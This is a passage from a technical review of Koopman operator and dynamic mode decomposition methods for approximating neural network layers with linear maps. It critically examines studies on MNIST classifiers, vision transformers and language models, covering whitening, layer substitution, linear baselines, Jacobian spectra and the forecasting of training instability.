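Before a fit, it is common to whiten the data, which means multiplying them by a matrix W that gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations. Kim and colleagues compute W from X and apply it to both X and Y. If X has full row rank, meaning that its columns span the whole state space, then (WX)⁺ = X⁺W⁻¹ for any invertible W, and the new DMD matrix is

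WY(WX)⁺ = WYX⁺W⁻¹ = WAW⁻¹.

This is the old matrix in new coordinates, so the eigenvalues, the eigenfunctions as functions of the original state, and the mode residuals are all unchanged. Kim and colleagues list whitening among the reasons their eigenvalue magnitudes differ from unwhitened ones, but whitening cannot change the eigenvalues when X has full row rank. It can when there are fewer snapshots than dimensions, because the rule for (WX)⁺ then generally fails.

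Kim and colleagues centre the data by subtracting the mean of X from X and the mean of Y from Y, which amounts to adding a constant function to the dictionary. The model with the added constant has the eigenvalues of the centred fit, plus an eigenvalue of 1 for the constant. The eigenvalues of the centred fit can differ from those of an uncentred fit when the states have a nonzero mean.

Truncation is sensitive to whitening even with plentiful data. Whitening gives every direction equal variance, so the singular values are all the same and there are no leading directions to keep. Any truncation has to happen before whitening or follow some other criterion. Whitening also changes the total fit error, because errors in directions that originally had little variance now count as much as errors in the others. It also changes the distance between Az and λz that the 2025 guide uses to rank modes.

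Conditioning also changes, sometimes greatly. The matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.5) has an eigenvector condition number of about 25. Measuring the second variable in units 12.5 times smaller changes the matrix to one with rows (0.9, 0.4) and (0, 0.5). The eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.5, but the condition number drops to 2.4, and truncating to any single direction now gives an eigenvalue of at most 0.983. The false growth therefore depended on both the truncation and the units. A condition number computed after whitening describes growth in the whitened coordinates, which may be larger or smaller than growth in the residual stream.

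## Replacing a trained layer with a linear operator

To test whether a fitted operator's errors affect the network's performance, researchers replace a trained layer with the operator and measure accuracy again. The Koopman studies that do this mostly use MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and networks far smaller than a language model.

### Stretching one layer into a trajectory

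A single layer gives only one transition per input, too few for delay coordinates. In *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, first circulated in 2024, Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2026) therefore insert ten extra layers directly before the one they want to replace, and train the new layers so that the network still classifies well. Each input then passes through twelve states: the vector that enters, the outputs of the ten inserted layers, and the output of the target layer, extended to the same width as the others if it is narrower. For a layer that maps 32 numbers to 16, each input gives a matrix with 32 rows and 12 columns. They place the matrices for up to 500 inputs side by side, stack h successive states into each column, and run DMD. The resulting modes, eigenvalues and amplitudes replace the layer.

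They test this on two plain feedforward networks with ReLU activations, which set negative entries to zero. One network decides which half of a yin-yang symbol a point in the plane falls in, and has hidden layers of 8, 6, 4 and 3 units. The other classifies MNIST digits, with hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 32 units. The best replacement scores 97.3% on Yin-Yang, compared with 98.4% for the original network, and 95.8% on MNIST, compared with 97.2%.

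Accuracy depends mostly on the delays. On MNIST, with 500 inputs and ten stacked states, accuracy is 92.04% after replacing the layer that maps 256 numbers to 128, 94.81% for the next layer and 95.80% for the one after that. With a single state (h = 1), which is ordinary DMD on the raw activations, accuracy falls to 66.66% for the first of these layers and 28.22% for the last. Stacking also raises the operator's maximum rank, which cannot exceed the length of the stacked vector. With ten states, that length is 2,560 for the first replaced layer and 640 for the last.

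It is less clear what computation the operator replaces. A model with ten delays needs ten successive states to make a prediction, and the tenth of the twelve states has already passed through nine of the inserted nonlinear layers. Unless the starting vector comes from somewhere else, most of the nonlinear computation happens before the operator is applied. The eigenvalues are also hard to attribute to the original layer, since ten of the eleven transitions belong to the inserted layers.

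Aswani and colleagues offer two further signs that delays linearize the layer. As h grows, the eigenvalues move out towards the unit circle, and the right singular vectors of the data, which are noisy at h = 1, become clean sinusoids. They caution that eigenvalues near the circle do not always come with better accuracy. The sinusoids are also doubtful evidence. The plots go up to h = 50, and a window of 50 states is longer than a twelve-state trajectory, so it has to span several inputs. The resulting sequence restarts every twelve steps, which makes it look periodic whatever the layer does.

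Aswani and colleagues do not report a plain linear baseline, a regression from the target layer's input to its output. The h = 1 result is a poor substitute because it fits one matrix to all eleven transitions, while the regression would fit only the target layer's transition. For comparison, logistic regression on the raw pixels gets about 92% on MNIST.

### Four nonlinear layers as one regression

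Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024), in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, replace almost the whole network at once. Theirs has five hidden layers of 20 units each, and the first of them is purely linear, so all the nonlinearity lies between the first hidden layer and the last. The state is the vector of 20 activations, and one time step covers four layers. Their procedure has five steps:

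1. Take a trained network and a set of images.
2. Run the images through it and record the first and last hidden states as snapshot pairs.
3. Fit a matrix K by EDMD.
4. Multiply K by the matrix B that recovers the state from the dictionary, and compress the product with a singular value decomposition.
5. Put the compressed matrix into the network in place of the four layers.

They use two dictionaries. The first contains monomials (products of activations such as x₁x₂²) up to a chosen total degree. The second contains the activations themselves and Gaussian functions, exp(−0.001‖x − c‖²), centred on randomly chosen recorded states c. Prediction error in the table is the average error in the last hidden state.

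| Dictionary | Functions | Accuracy | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monomials to degree 1 | 21 | 79.71% | 6.62 |
| Monomials to degree 2 | 231 | 93.54% | 3.23 |
| Gaussian | 231 | 94.69% | 2.38 |
| Monomials to degree 3 | 1,771 | 95.67% | 2.00 |
| Gaussian | 1,771 | 96.01% | 1.32 |
| Original network | – | 95.62% | – |

The first row is the linear baseline, although the paper doesn't label it as one. Its dictionary contains a constant and the 20 activations, so EDMD reduces to linear regression between the two layers. Nonlinear observables therefore recover about 16 percentage points of accuracy that a linear map loses, and this is the clearest such comparison among the Koopman substitution studies. But the comparison only measures how well a linear map imitates this particular network. With the linear map in place, the whole network is a linear classifier of pixels, and one trained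 directly for the task would score much higher than 79.71%.

The Koopman operator itself does little here. Write the lifted first states as the rows of Φ(X) and the lifted last states as the rows of Φ(Y). EDMD gives K = Φ(X)⁺Φ(Y), and Φ(Y)B = Y because B recovers the state. The matrix that goes into the network is then

KB = Φ(X)⁺Φ(Y)B = Φ(X)⁺Y,

which is the least-squares regression of the last hidden state on the dictionary. The part of K that predicts the other observables drops out. Since the network applies the matrix only once, it makes no difference whether the dictionary spans an invariant subspace, and the limits on finite linear models from the previous section don't come into play. A good score for this matrix is evidence that a polynomial of low degree approximates four small layers well on digit images. It leaves open whether they have linear dynamics in any coordinates.

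Sugishita and colleagues also tried far larger dictionaries, in which each activation can be raised to a power of up to four. That gives 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) functions, which they could handle only in a compressed tensor format. Prediction was already adequate with powers up to three, so they infer that high-order nonlinearity is unnecessary. They acknowledge that a dictionary with powers up to three still includes products of very high total degree. The table supports the inference better because it limits total degree.

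The compression keeps only the s largest singular values of KB. Keeping more than about ten of the 20 hardly changes accuracy. No more than ten could affect the answer, because the output layer multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix with ten rows, one per digit.

The accurate replacements are larger than the four layers they replace, which have 1,680 weights and biases in total. The matrix for 231 monomials has 4,620 entries, and the one for 1,771 has 35,420. With between 20% and 40% of the original parameters, the method scores about 80%. This beats pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, as long as neither method gets further training. But the linear baseline scores roughly the same with 420 parameters, and a full-rank replacement within 40% of the original size has room for only about six Gaussian functions alongside the activations, so nonlinear observables contribute little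 to the advantage over pruning. After five epochs of fine-tuning, the method only matches structured pruning, which removes whole units, at small sizes, and does worse than both structured and unstructured pruning at larger ones. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, follow the same pattern.

The study also shows that accuracy is a poor measure of how well the hidden state is predicted. As the number of Gaussian functions grows, accuracy levels off while the prediction error keeps falling. In some correctly classified examples, several of the 20 predicted activations are visibly wrong. The network's answer is whichever output is largest, so large errors in the hidden state can leave the answer unchanged.

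The largest Gaussian dictionary scores 0.39 percentage points higher than the original network, so its predictions must differ from the network's on at least 39 of the 10,000 test images. Sugishita and colleagues fitted the matrix only to the 58,052 training images that the network had classified correctly, which may explain the higher score.

### Learning from the network's answers

Least squares fits all variation in the activations, including variation that has no effect on the classification. Kimura and Ohkubo (2026), in *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation*, instead use knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". They want a model suited to optical chips, which multiply matrices efficiently but can't easily compute nonlinear functions. A model with one simple nonlinear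 stage followed by a single matrix would suit these chips.

The student reduces each image to its first 20 principal components, rescales them, computes monomials and applies one matrix to get ten scores, one per digit. It no longer uses the teacher's hidden states. Its training loss is

αT² · KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) · CE(true label, student).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the true label a low probability. The temperature T divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong digits have relatively high probability under the teacher. Kimura and Ohkubo set α to 0.9 and T to 2. This loss has no closed-form solution, so they train the matrix by gradient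 steps.

When the teacher has the same shape as Sugishita and colleagues' network, the student with 231 monomials averages 95.98% accuracy over ten runs, compared with 93.96% for least squares between the hidden layers. With 1,771 monomials, the averages are 96.77% and 95.89%. Distillation therefore produces about a third fewer errors than least squares at the smaller size and a fifth fewer at the larger. With 231 monomials, its accuracy also varies less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.42. When the teacher is ResNet18, a much deeper image classifier, the student is still more accurate than least squares on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but less accurate than the teacher.

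The student outperforms its small teacher, which averages 95.88%, at both dictionary sizes. The teacher cannot be the only source of that gain, because the loss also contains the true labels. With α at zero, the method would be logistic regression on monomials of principal components, with no teacher. Kimura and Ohkubo don't report that run, so it is unclear from their results how much of the gain comes from distillation and how much from using a loss suited to classification. They also don't report results for a first-degree dictionary, which would be the plain linear baseline.

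Another of their controls, which bears on the earlier study, kept least squares but replaced the network's first hidden layer with principal components of the pixels, which depend only on the images. Accuracy fell only from 93.96% to 93.25% with 231 monomials, and from 95.89% to 95.86% with 1,771. These small drops suggest that the polynomial regression's success is due more to MNIST than to the coordinates the network had learned.

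### An encoder, a matrix and a decoder

Aswani and Jabari (2026), in *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, let a neural network choose the observables. They start from feedforward networks with residual blocks, which, like transformer layers, add their output to the running vector. The snapshot pair consists of x, the vector after the first layer, and y, the vector just before the final classifier. They centre, project, rescale and rotate the two sets of vectors so that they share one space. An encoder E then lifts x, a matrix K advances it, and a decoder D returns it to the original space. The training loss adds four terms, with adjustable weights:

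- reconstruction, ‖x − D(E(x))‖²
- linear prediction, ‖E(y) − K E(x)‖²
- state prediction, ‖y − D(K E(x))‖²
- encoder isometry, (‖x‖² − ‖E(x)‖²)²

The first and last terms apply to y as well. The isometry term is meant to preserve the shape of the data, meaning which points lie close together and form clusters. In this form it compares only lengths, so two vectors of equal length could move closer together or farther apart without increasing the term. In practice, the encoder with the heaviest isometry penalty best preserved the clusters and holes of the original data.

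Replacing the intermediate layers with the autoencoder lowers accuracy from 99.31% to 98.75% on a three-class version of Yin-Yang and from 99.03% to 98.53% on MNIST. The MNIST encoder maps 784 numbers to 800 observables through a nonlinear layer of 1,000 units, and the decoder has another such layer. The replacement as a whole is therefore a nonlinear network, although the matrix in the middle is linear. Aswani and Jabari do not report a linear regression from x to y, so it is unknown how much the encoder contributes.

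They write K as the k-th power of exp(G/k), where G is a trained matrix, so that K can act in k small steps. Decoding after each step gives a path from x to y. To compare this path with the original network's, they join all points closer than a fixed distance and count the separate clusters. Aswani (2025) reports the counts for MNIST in a poster. In the original network, the count goes from 8,594 to 2,487, 123, 10 and then 11 over successive layers. Over the autoencoder's ten steps, it falls from 8,633 to 9, with 2,305 clusters at the third step and 49 at the sixth.

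Both sequences of cluster counts end near ten, the number of digits. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the joining distance was 0.166 for the network and 0.14 for the autoencoder. The count would probably fall in a similar way along almost any smooth path from each x to its y, even a straight line, because the endpoints are tightly clustered. The autoencoder was not trained on the intermediate layers, and matching cluster counts would not show that it passes through the same states.

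The editing experiment uses the linearity of K. To make the model forget a digit, Aswani and Jabari find that digit's cluster among the lifted outputs and apply the inverse of K to find the lifted inputs that lead there. The inverse always exists because K is a matrix exponential. They then use EMMET, an algorithm designed for editing transformer weights, to alter K so that it maps those inputs to another cluster and the rest as before. For example, they map the fours to the cluster for nines.

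Accuracy on the targeted digit drops to zero in every case, from 99.23% for ones, 98.29% for fours and 98.01% for sevens, and Aswani and Jabari report no harm to the other digits. On Yin-Yang the edits mostly fail, and accuracy on the targeted classes falls only to 85.01%, 78.88% and 62.52%. They attribute the difference to neural collapse, which occurs in their MNIST network but not in their Yin-Yang network. In neural collapse, a well-trained classifier tends to gather each class into a tight cluster just before the output.

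The edit changes the surrogate and leaves the original network's weights as they were. Simply deleting the classifier's output for "four" would also bring accuracy on fours to zero, without any Koopman model. The experiment does show that one can edit K selectively when the classes are well separated. Aswani and Jabari leave the interpretation of K's eigenvalues to future work.

### What plain regression achieves in language models

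Three studies from 2026 fit ordinary linear maps to parts of transformers, without a lift. They measure the resulting loss in performance by perplexity, which falls as a language model gets better at predicting the next token. A model that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced the feedforward network in one layer at a time with a linear map, in six models. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, each replacement raised perplexity by between 0.38% and 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer's feedforward network raised perplexity more than sixfold. If a Koopman model did well in the layers where perplexity rose only slightly, that would not be evidence for its choice of observables, because a linear map on the raw activations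 also does well there.

There is no rule for predicting which layers a linear map can approximate well. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measures the share of a block's output variance that the best linear map explains on text held out from the fit. In the smallest GPT-2, it is 99.6% for the third block and 22% for the ninth. For the second block, it is 95% in GPT-2 but 45% in Pythia-160m, which has the same width, depth and activation function. The baseline therefore has to come from the same layer of the same trained model.

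The linear baseline also has to be an exact least-squares solution. When Whipp trained a linear map on GPT-2's second block by gradient descent, the map explained only about 25% of the variance after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution explains 95%. The activations vary so much more in some directions than in others that gradient descent takes about 50,000 steps to converge. A Koopman autoencoder could easily beat a linear map trained for only 3,000 steps.

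Whipp then added products of activations to the exact linear map, in a compact form with 16 learned combinations. The explained variance rose by less than one percentage point in the median block and by at most 13 points. On MNIST, second-degree terms had raised Sugishita and colleagues' result from 79.71% to 93.54%. The two tests differ in scale. A full second-degree dictionary for GPT-2's 768 activations would contain 296,065 functions, and Whipp's probe covers only a small part of that space. Still, the success of low-degree polynomials on a 20-unit digit classifier is no reason to expect the same in a language model.

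The variance a linear map explains does not reliably predict how replacing a layer with that map will affect the model's output. In llama-160m, a linear map explains 96% of the variance in the first block, yet using it raises perplexity by 76 points. In GPT-2's first block, the map explains only 79%, but perplexity rises by just 2.6 points. In GPT-2's third block the map explains 99.6%, but almost all of that comes from one dominant direction, and for the median output activation the map explains just 16%. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found a similar problem with truncation. Projecting GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the leading 256 of 768 principal components kept about 99.9% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 145. Ten singular values were enough for Sugishita and colleagues' digit classifier, but a variance threshold is evidently a risky way to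 choose the rank in a language model.

Fine-tuning after a substitution can hide how much worse the linear replacement is than the original layer. Whipp trained a linear replacement for GPT-2's second block for 200 more steps on Wikipedia text, which brought perplexity 6.92 points below that of the untouched model. With the same extra training, the original block brought it 20.70 points below. The apparent improvement came from adapting to the test material, which the linear map did less well than the original block.

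Salfati also tested whether single-layer results hold when several layers are replaced. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B, including attention, with a linear map raises perplexity by 1.71 points from a baseline of about 11. Replacing five blocks one after another raises it by 151 points. The errors accumulate in the residual stream. In addition, a linear map fitted to one layer is valid only for the states that the intact layers before it produce. Each replacement changes the inputs to later blocks, which lowers the share of the output that a linear map can explain from 94% to 60%.

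## One linear map for the depth of a vision transformer

The studies in the previous section replaced one stretch of a network at a time. A single map for the whole depth needs layers that do similar work. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) argues that many layers of vision transformers do. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The models in this study also have a class token, which collects information about the whole image, and four registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image.

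### A few blocks, used repeatedly

The block-recurrent hypothesis is that a trained vision transformer with L layers can be rewritten with k blocks, where k is much smaller than L. The first block runs n₁ times in a row, the second n₂ times, and so on, for a total of L runs. The rewritten network has to match the original's states at every layer, not just its final output, to within an average error ε.

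The idea came from comparing a token's state at different layers. The cosine similarity is high within contiguous groups of layers, or phases, and lower between them. Since similar states can come from different computations, Jacobs and colleagues build surrogates to test whether the layers in a phase reuse the same computation. An algorithm chooses the phase boundaries, and they train one transformer block per phase to reproduce the original states. Their main target is the 12-layer Base version of DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels. They then freeze each model and train a small readout on top of it.

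| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth-estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Surrogate, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Surrogate, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 Small | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 Base | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

The two-block surrogate keeps 96% of the original model's classification accuracy, and the three-block surrogate keeps 98%. The surrogates do worse on segmentation, which labels every pixel, and on estimating distances in a scene. On both tasks even the four-block surrogate is worse than DINOv2 Small, so reusing blocks loses more local detail than information about the whole image.

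The blocks are also reused less strictly than the hypothesis suggests. Each block receives the number of the layer it is imitating, and a small network turns that number into scaling factors, so the map changes from layer to layer. Adding this feature partway through a cumulative series of improvements raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2%. Jacobs and colleagues don't report results for the finished surrogate without it.

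They also swapped layers inside DINOv2 Base. Replacing up to three layers with others from the same phase preserved accuracy, but using layers from a different phase made it collapse. This is good evidence that the phases are more than a pattern in the similarity plots, though layers in the same phase are also closer together in depth, so a better test would compare swaps over equal distances. Some of the effect comes from the architecture, since in smaller networks the surrogates reconstructed untrained transformers better than trained ones.

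Applying exactly the same block at every layer would not make the depth linear. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch with a single block applied 12 or 24 times. At the Base width, accuracy is 77.9%, compared with 78.9% for separate layers, but at the Small width it is only 68.1%, compared with 78.2%. In the Base-width model, the block behaves differently at different steps. Its attention locates the object best around the middle steps, while classification stays poor for about six steps and then improves sharply. A nonlinear block can do this because its effect on a given direction depends on the current state, whereas a matrix has the same effect on that direction at every state.

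### What went into the DMD fit

For the DMD analysis, Jacobs and colleagues switched to DINOv2 Giant, which has 40 layers and states 1,536 numbers wide. They fitted each of the three token groups separately:

1. At every depth, take the class token's state, the average of the four register states, or the average of all the patch states.
2. Scale the result to length 1. The raw states grow longer with depth, so only their direction is kept.
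3. Pair each state with the one a layer later, which gives 40 snapshot pairs from one trajectory.
4. Run exact DMD at rank 10, without a constant offset.

The eigenvalues lie just inside the unit circle and close to the positive real axis. The class token's eigenvalues are closest to 1, the registers' are slightly more spread out, and the patches' have the widest range of angles and the strongest contraction. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the dynamics in the late layers are low-rank and nearly neutral, with patterns that shrink slowly and rotate little, and that the class token has the longest memory.

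Much of that conclusion cannot come from this fit. One matrix covers all 40 layers, so it contains nothing specific to the late layers. The fit also cannot show that the dynamics are low-rank, because Jacobs and colleagues chose the rank of 10. The evidence for a late, low-rank regime comes from a separate measurement, in which they collected the changes in direction of individual tokens from one layer to the next. Two measures of the rank of those changes fall steadily, to about six in the final phase.

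Eigenvalues near 1 are also weak evidence by themselves, because a no-change prediction has eigenvalues of exactly 1 and fits well whenever successive states are similar. The fit also has no offset, so it needs an eigenvalue near 1 to preserve the part of the direction that all 41 states share. Limiting the fit to rank 10 avoids the perfect fit that 40 pairs in 1,536 dimensions would automatically give at full rank. But Jacobs and colleagues report no forecast error for DMD, no comparison with a no-change prediction and no test on other images. Their project page has instructions for reproducing the surrogates but not the DMD fits.

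The results from their surrogates are a reason to run a forecast test. DMD learns to predict each state from the true preceding state, as the three-block surrogate did in the first stage of the ablation. Trained only that way, the surrogate scored 3.9% on ImageNet. Its accuracy rose to 72.7% when training also had it continue from its own predictions. Even with nonlinear blocks, the surrogate's one-step accuracy evidently did not carry over to twelve steps.

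### What scaling and averaging do to the eigenvalues

Jacobs and colleagues interpret an eigenvalue's modulus as contraction on the sphere of unit-length states, and say that the scaling explains why no eigenvalue lies outside the unit circle. A two-dimensional example shows that neither claim follows. For three vectors at angles of 0°, 10° and 30°, the matrix that maps the first to the second and the second to the third has eigenvalues of 1.76 and 1.12, even though all three vectors have unit length. With angles of 0°, 20° and 30°, the path slows down instead of speeding up, and the eigenvalues are 0.89 and 0.57. Neither case includes a neighbouring path, so neither can show whether paths converge.

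This may matter for the class token, which made sharp turns near the end when Jacobs and colleagues measured how far each token turns per layer. The registers turned least. A late speed-up increases the eigenvalues' moduli, so eigenvalues closest to 1 could partly reflect those sharp turns instead of a long memory.

Averaging the patches adds another difficulty because it favors the movement they share. DINOv2 divides the 224-pixel images into 256 patches. If each patch's movement consisted of a shared part and an independent part of equal variance, the average would keep the shared part and cut the variance of the independent part to 1/256. The shared part would then dominate the fitted data however the individual patches moved. Jacobs and colleagues also report that the singular values fall off slowest for the class token and fastest for the patches, and infer that the patches have the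 simplest dynamics. But the number of tokens that went into each state rises in the same order, from one to four to 256. Fitting individual patches, or averages of four patches, would help to show whether the faster fall-off comes from simpler dynamics or from averaging.

Using one map for all layers is somewhat inconsistent with the block-recurrent hypothesis, which requires several distinct blocks. The speed at which tokens turn also changes abruptly at the phase boundaries. Fitting a separate map to each phase would be more consistent, but one trajectory has too few layers for this. Pooling the trajectories of many images would supply enough pairs of states from consecutive layers, and Jacobs and colleagues already used 10,000 images for other measurements.

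Language models give a more specific reason to doubt a single near-neutral map (a later section gives the measured effect of pooling their layers). If one matrix A advanced the state at every layer, each layer's contribution would be A times the previous layer's contribution. With a normal A whose eigenvalues are near 1, successive contributions would point in similar directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite in five of seven families of language models. The cosine similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers averages about −0.2, while the contributions of layers farther apart are mostly unrelated or reinforce each other. The effect is absent early in training and strengthens as training continues. The paper cites positive similarities in vision transformers, so a near-neutral map may suit DINOv2 better than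 it would suit most language models.

### Convergence and perturbations

Researchers can test whether small differences between states fade with depth directly on the network, without DMD. Jacobs and colleagues first compared the direction of each state with that of the final state. The cosine similarity follows an S-shaped curve and levels off near 1, and the average paths for five image classes end in separate, compact regions.

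Some rise towards 1 is unavoidable because, at the final layer, the last state is compared with itself. For a path made of independent random steps of equal size in many dimensions, the similarity at layer ℓ is about √(ℓ/L), or 0.87 already at layer 30 of 40, so only the levelling off suggests that the direction settles.

They then added a small random vector to the state at one layer and followed the result. On average, the perturbed path bends back towards the original. This is more direct evidence of stability than the eigenvalues, but part of the effect could come from the state growing while the perturbation does not. Suppose a state has length 10 and the perturbation has length 1, at a right angle to it. The original and perturbed states then differ in direction by 5.7°. If later layers lengthen the original part to 40 and leave the perturbation unchanged, the difference falls to 1.4°,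 even though the perturbation has not shrunk. Comparing the perturbation's absolute size before and after those layers would show how much they shrink it.

The results for patches are also hard to interpret. In the main text, Jacobs and colleagues report that a perturbation changes the final direction less the deeper they inject it. In a figure caption, they report the opposite, that it has less effect when more layers remain. Only the caption's version would show perturbations fading over the layers. The main text's version could mean that perturbations grow, or only that a fixed-size vector turns a long state less than a short one. For the class token, late perturbations have more effect.

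In language models, how well the residual stream recovers from a perturbation depends on the layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to various points in the plane of its first two principal components. Its path recovered best when they moved it in the middle layers, and often ended far from the original when they moved it at the first or last layer. A single set of eigenvalues for the whole depth would hide this variation.

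The evidence for reusable blocks therefore comes from the surrogates and layer swaps, and does not depend on DMD. The evidence for late, low-dimensional convergence comes from the measurements of rank, direction and perturbation. Only the claims that the spectrum is nearly neutral and that the class token has a longer memory rely on DMD alone, and they are the least tested.

### A derivative at a point and a slope through a population

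The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of its partial derivatives at one state. Multiplying it by a small change in the input approximates the resulting change in the output. DMD instead fits one matrix to many observed states, so the matrix describes how outputs vary across those states and contains no information about directions in which the states never varied.

The cubing function f(x) = x³ illustrates the difference. Its Jacobian is the derivative 3x², which is 0 at x = 0 and 3 at both x = 1 and x = −1. If the data are evenly divided between x = 1 and x = −1, the least-squares slope is only 1. With normally distributed data of mean 0 and variance 1, the slope and the average derivative are both 3. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this result, due to Charles Stein. For Gaussian states, the average Jacobian equals the matrix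 of a least-squares fit with an offset. For other distributions, the two differ by the covariance between the output and a term that measures how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The DINOv2 fit is further from any layer's Jacobian because it has no offset and mixes the transitions of 40 layers.

How well an average represents individual inputs depends on the layer. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the leading output directions of Jacobians taken at different inputs to Gemma-2-2B. Their overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches about 0.8 in early and late layers and is lower in the middle layers. An individual Jacobian also depends on the surrounding text, which *How to track your tangent space* (2026) treats as a source of noise.

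Another linear description, the "detached Jacobian" from *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), is a matrix that exactly reproduces the model's output for one input. It holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values for that input. Because it leaves out how those parts would respond to a change, it is unsuitable for studying perturbations.

### What the Jacobians of language models look like

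Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They averaged the Jacobians at each layer and computed the eigenvalues of the average. For OLMo they repeated this at three stages of training, starting with the random initial weights.

They call the individual Jacobians exact, but they ran each state through its layer as if it were the only token in the text. Attention then has only one position to read from, so a change in the state cannot change the attention weights. The Jacobians are exact for that setting but omit part of how the layer responds within a real passage.

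The clearest pattern is that non-normality falls with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts measured it in Llama as the part of a Jacobian's size that its eigenvalues don't account for. From their figures, the eigenvalues account for about 17% of the squared size in the early layers and 78% near the end. Late Jacobians are also close to symmetric, largely because of the skip connection, which passes a layer's input through unchanged. The layer's own contribution is far from symmetric at every depth, but late in the network it is smaller relative to the part passed through. The skip connection could also help explain why DMD gives eigenvalues near 1 in DINOv2.

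Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which they interpret as rotation and say is invisible to DMD on averaged states. They are right that one global matrix cannot show differences between layers, and a rank-10 fit can contain at most five complex pairs. But the percentage is weak evidence of learned rotation, because a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers has on average only about 51 real eigenvalues, so nearly 99% are complex. The size of the angles matters more than the number of complex pairs. The comparison is also between different kinds of model, and the eigenvalues in the Jacobian study come from an average too, taken over passages instead of tokens.

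Elsewhere they cite the DINOv2 results as support for their own finding that dimensionality falls with depth. They credit DMD with showing that the rank falls, but that evidence came from the changes in individual tokens, as described above, so the agreement between the two studies does not depend on DMD.

To test dimensionality themselves, they multiply the Jacobians of successive layers, which estimates how a small change early in the network affects its output. In Llama, the product over all 32 layers has an effective rank of 6.7, so a perturbation of the 4,096-dimensional stream can reach the output through only about seven directions. In OLMo, the effective rank is about 326 before training and 42 after, so training produces most of the narrowing.

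To find out whether the eigenvalues cause it, Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur decomposition, which writes any square matrix as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*.

Here Q is a change to orthogonal axes, Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues, and N has entries only above the diagonal. N is zero exactly when J is normal. Removing N from every layer leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, but in Llama it raises the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45.4. Doubling N lowers the effective rank to 2.5. The other two trained models respond the same way, while the untrained OLMo hardly changes.

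Two stacks of layers can therefore have identical eigenvalues at every depth but differ more than sixfold in how many directions reach the output. Jacobs and colleagues don't report how non-normal their DMD matrices are, so even if the linear model were accurate, we couldn't tell from the eigenvalues how much a perturbation could grow before it fades.

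## Predicting unstable training from layer-by-layer spectra

Training a transformer sometimes diverges, meaning the error shoots up and never recovers, wasting the money spent on the run. Kim and colleagues try to forecast this from the eigenvalues of a network with its initial random weights. Their method, Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling, fits a separate matrix to each layer, whereas the DINOv2 analysis fitted one to the whole depth. Anyone can also check its forecast against the outcome of training. Their February 2026 preprint contains the detailed tables, and they published a revised version in August.

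### From a forward pass to a risk score

The default procedure has six steps:

1. Run a batch of examples through the untrained network once.
2. At each layer, take 2,048 token states as they enter and the same states as they leave. These are the snapshot pairs.
3. Centre and whiten the pairs.
4. Fit a matrix by DMD at rank 32 and compute its eigenvalues.
5. Discard modes with a residual above 0.1.
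6. Compute the share of eigenvalues whose modulus lies between 0.90 and 1.05.

That share is called the near-unit mass, and a higher value means a higher predicted risk. Eigenvalues above 1.05 count as expansive and those below 0.80 as over-damped. For 768-dimensional states, the analysis takes about three seconds per layer on one GPU.

The truncation and the filter both affect the score. Whitened data have no leading directions, so the choice of 32 directions is close to arbitrary unless truncation comes before whitening. The filter is more likely to keep eigenvalues near 1, because a direction that the layer barely changes has a small residual even if the change is nonlinear. A direction that the layer changes a lot passes only if the change is nearly linear. The filter also cannot restore directions that the truncation removed.

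### Why preserving length might be dangerous

The theoretical argument starts from a vector x that points in a random direction and has length 1. If A is a normal d by d matrix, the expected squared length of Ax is the average of the squared moduli of its eigenvalues:

E‖Ax‖² = (|λ₁|² + … + |λ_d|²) / d.

If a share M of the eigenvalues has modulus of at least 0.90, this average is at least 0.81M. If no modulus exceeds 1.05, the average is at most 1.10. A layer with a high near-unit mass and no larger eigenvalues is therefore nearly isometric, meaning it roughly preserves lengths.

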